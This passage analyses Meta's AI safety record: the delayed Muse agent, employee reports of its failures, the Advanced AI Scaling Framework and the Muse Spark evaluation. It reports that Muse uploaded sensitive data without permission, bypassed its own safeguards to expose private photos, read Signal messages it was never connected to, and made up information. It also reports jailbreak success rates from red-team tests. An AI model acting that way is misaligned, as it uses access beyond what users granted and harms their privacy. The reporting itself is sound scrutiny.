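Zuckerberg was almost certainly referring to the delay of Muse, Meta's personal agent, which can send emails, make payments and book travel through a user's other apps. ETV Bharat calls Muse a model, but Meta had released its Muse Spark model in April. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told Reuters that the company had postponed the agent in April to make it more secure, according to NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*. Meta launched the agent on 8 September, for adults only.

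The delay of about five months was a significant sacrifice, because competitors were also building agents and Zuckerberg had called personal AI central to the company's future. It counts against the idea that Meta's structure always leads it to put growth first. But neither executive said whether safety staff had asked for the delay or who had opposed it, so the delay doesn't show that staff won a dispute.

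Meta also launched with known problems. That week, employees testing the agent reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission and bypassed its own safeguards to expose someone's private iCloud photos. Shah said Muse had met the company's minimum requirements, and that nobody could promise it would never make a mistake.

Employees kept reporting failures after the launch. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* describes more than two dozen internal posts that Reuters reviewed in November. One employee received two bank balances, though he had never discussed banking with Muse. Another got a reminder to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had not connected. Working with Reuters, staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, got Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop. Muse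 used broad permissions granted during setup and bypassed Meta's own tool for connecting apps. Meta called the cases isolated and said the agent had made up the information in many of the apparent leaks. Reuters couldn't establish whether the bank balances were real.

Zuckerberg argued in his post that labs don't need outside pressure to be careful, because people will reject agents that don't follow their wishes and companies will be liable for harm. The delay fits this argument, since an agent that leaks private email is a bad product. But Muse had more than 10 million downloads by November, and about a quarter of the people with accounts returned each day. The failures had not deterred many people at first, though customers may leave later if the problems continue. Meta's terms of service also make users responsible for what the agent does, which weakens his claim about liability if courts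 uphold the terms.

### Meta's framework for advanced models

Meta has a safety framework too, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It replaced the Frontier AI Framework in April 2026, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called it a more rigorous version.

Before a release, a model goes through these steps:

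1. Staff test it, usually without its safeguards, to see whether it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe.
2. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a risk level, which determines the safeguards the model needs.
3. Staff assess the risk that remains once those safeguards are in place.
4. One of the same two executives approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. A later section of the framework says that releases need the Chief AI Officer's approval.

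The Director is the closest thing to a head of safety in this process but works under the Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for the company's AI. The framework requires the Chief AI Officer to give the Director enough staff, money and computing power to do the job, which is more than Facebook is known to have promised its integrity teams. It also includes plans for an anonymous channel for employees to report breaches. But all reports would eventually go to these two executives as well as the internal governance department, so a complaint that the Chief AI Officer had approved a dangerous model would also go to that officer.

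Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) applies the framework to a model released in July. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks. With safeguards, it judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model. In one test, attempts to trick the model into answering harmful requests succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, down from 25.2 per cent for the previous version. This is good evidence that Meta's safety staff can get substantial work into a product. Like other labs' reports, the report does not show whether any safety staff wanted to delay the release.

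### What recurred, and for which harms

The dispute over the companions suggests that the Facebook pattern can occur without a ranked feed. Safety staff asked for a modest protection, an executive reportedly refused it, and Meta went further only after public criticism. This supports an explanation based on Zuckerberg's control, though his own views could explain it just as well. It gives less support to the idea that A/B tests caused the refusals, because no test results appear in reports of the dispute.

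The Muse delay suggests that the same executives are willing to postpone a product when the person likely to be harmed is a customer who might stop using it. A parent worried about a teenager's chatbot had less influence, because the teenager was the user and may have enjoyed the conversations. The kind of harm therefore seems to matter as well as the structure, but two cases are too few to show how much.

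These cases also mostly involve harms to users through sexualised conversations, lost privacy and misinformation, whereas safety frameworks focus on capabilities that could pose severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that twelve companies, including Meta, had published policies of this kind. A model that flirts with a 13-year-old does not cross any of the catastrophic-risk thresholds in Meta's framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* places content safety outside the framework, though the company has a separate review for new products.

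The companion dispute is therefore a closer precedent for OpenAI staff who work on emotional dependence or teenagers' safety than for those who test whether a model can help make a weapon. No public document shows Meta refusing a request from its staff to hold back a model because of a catastrophic risk. But New Mexico sued over harm to children, so its lawyers had little reason to ask for memos about biological weapons.
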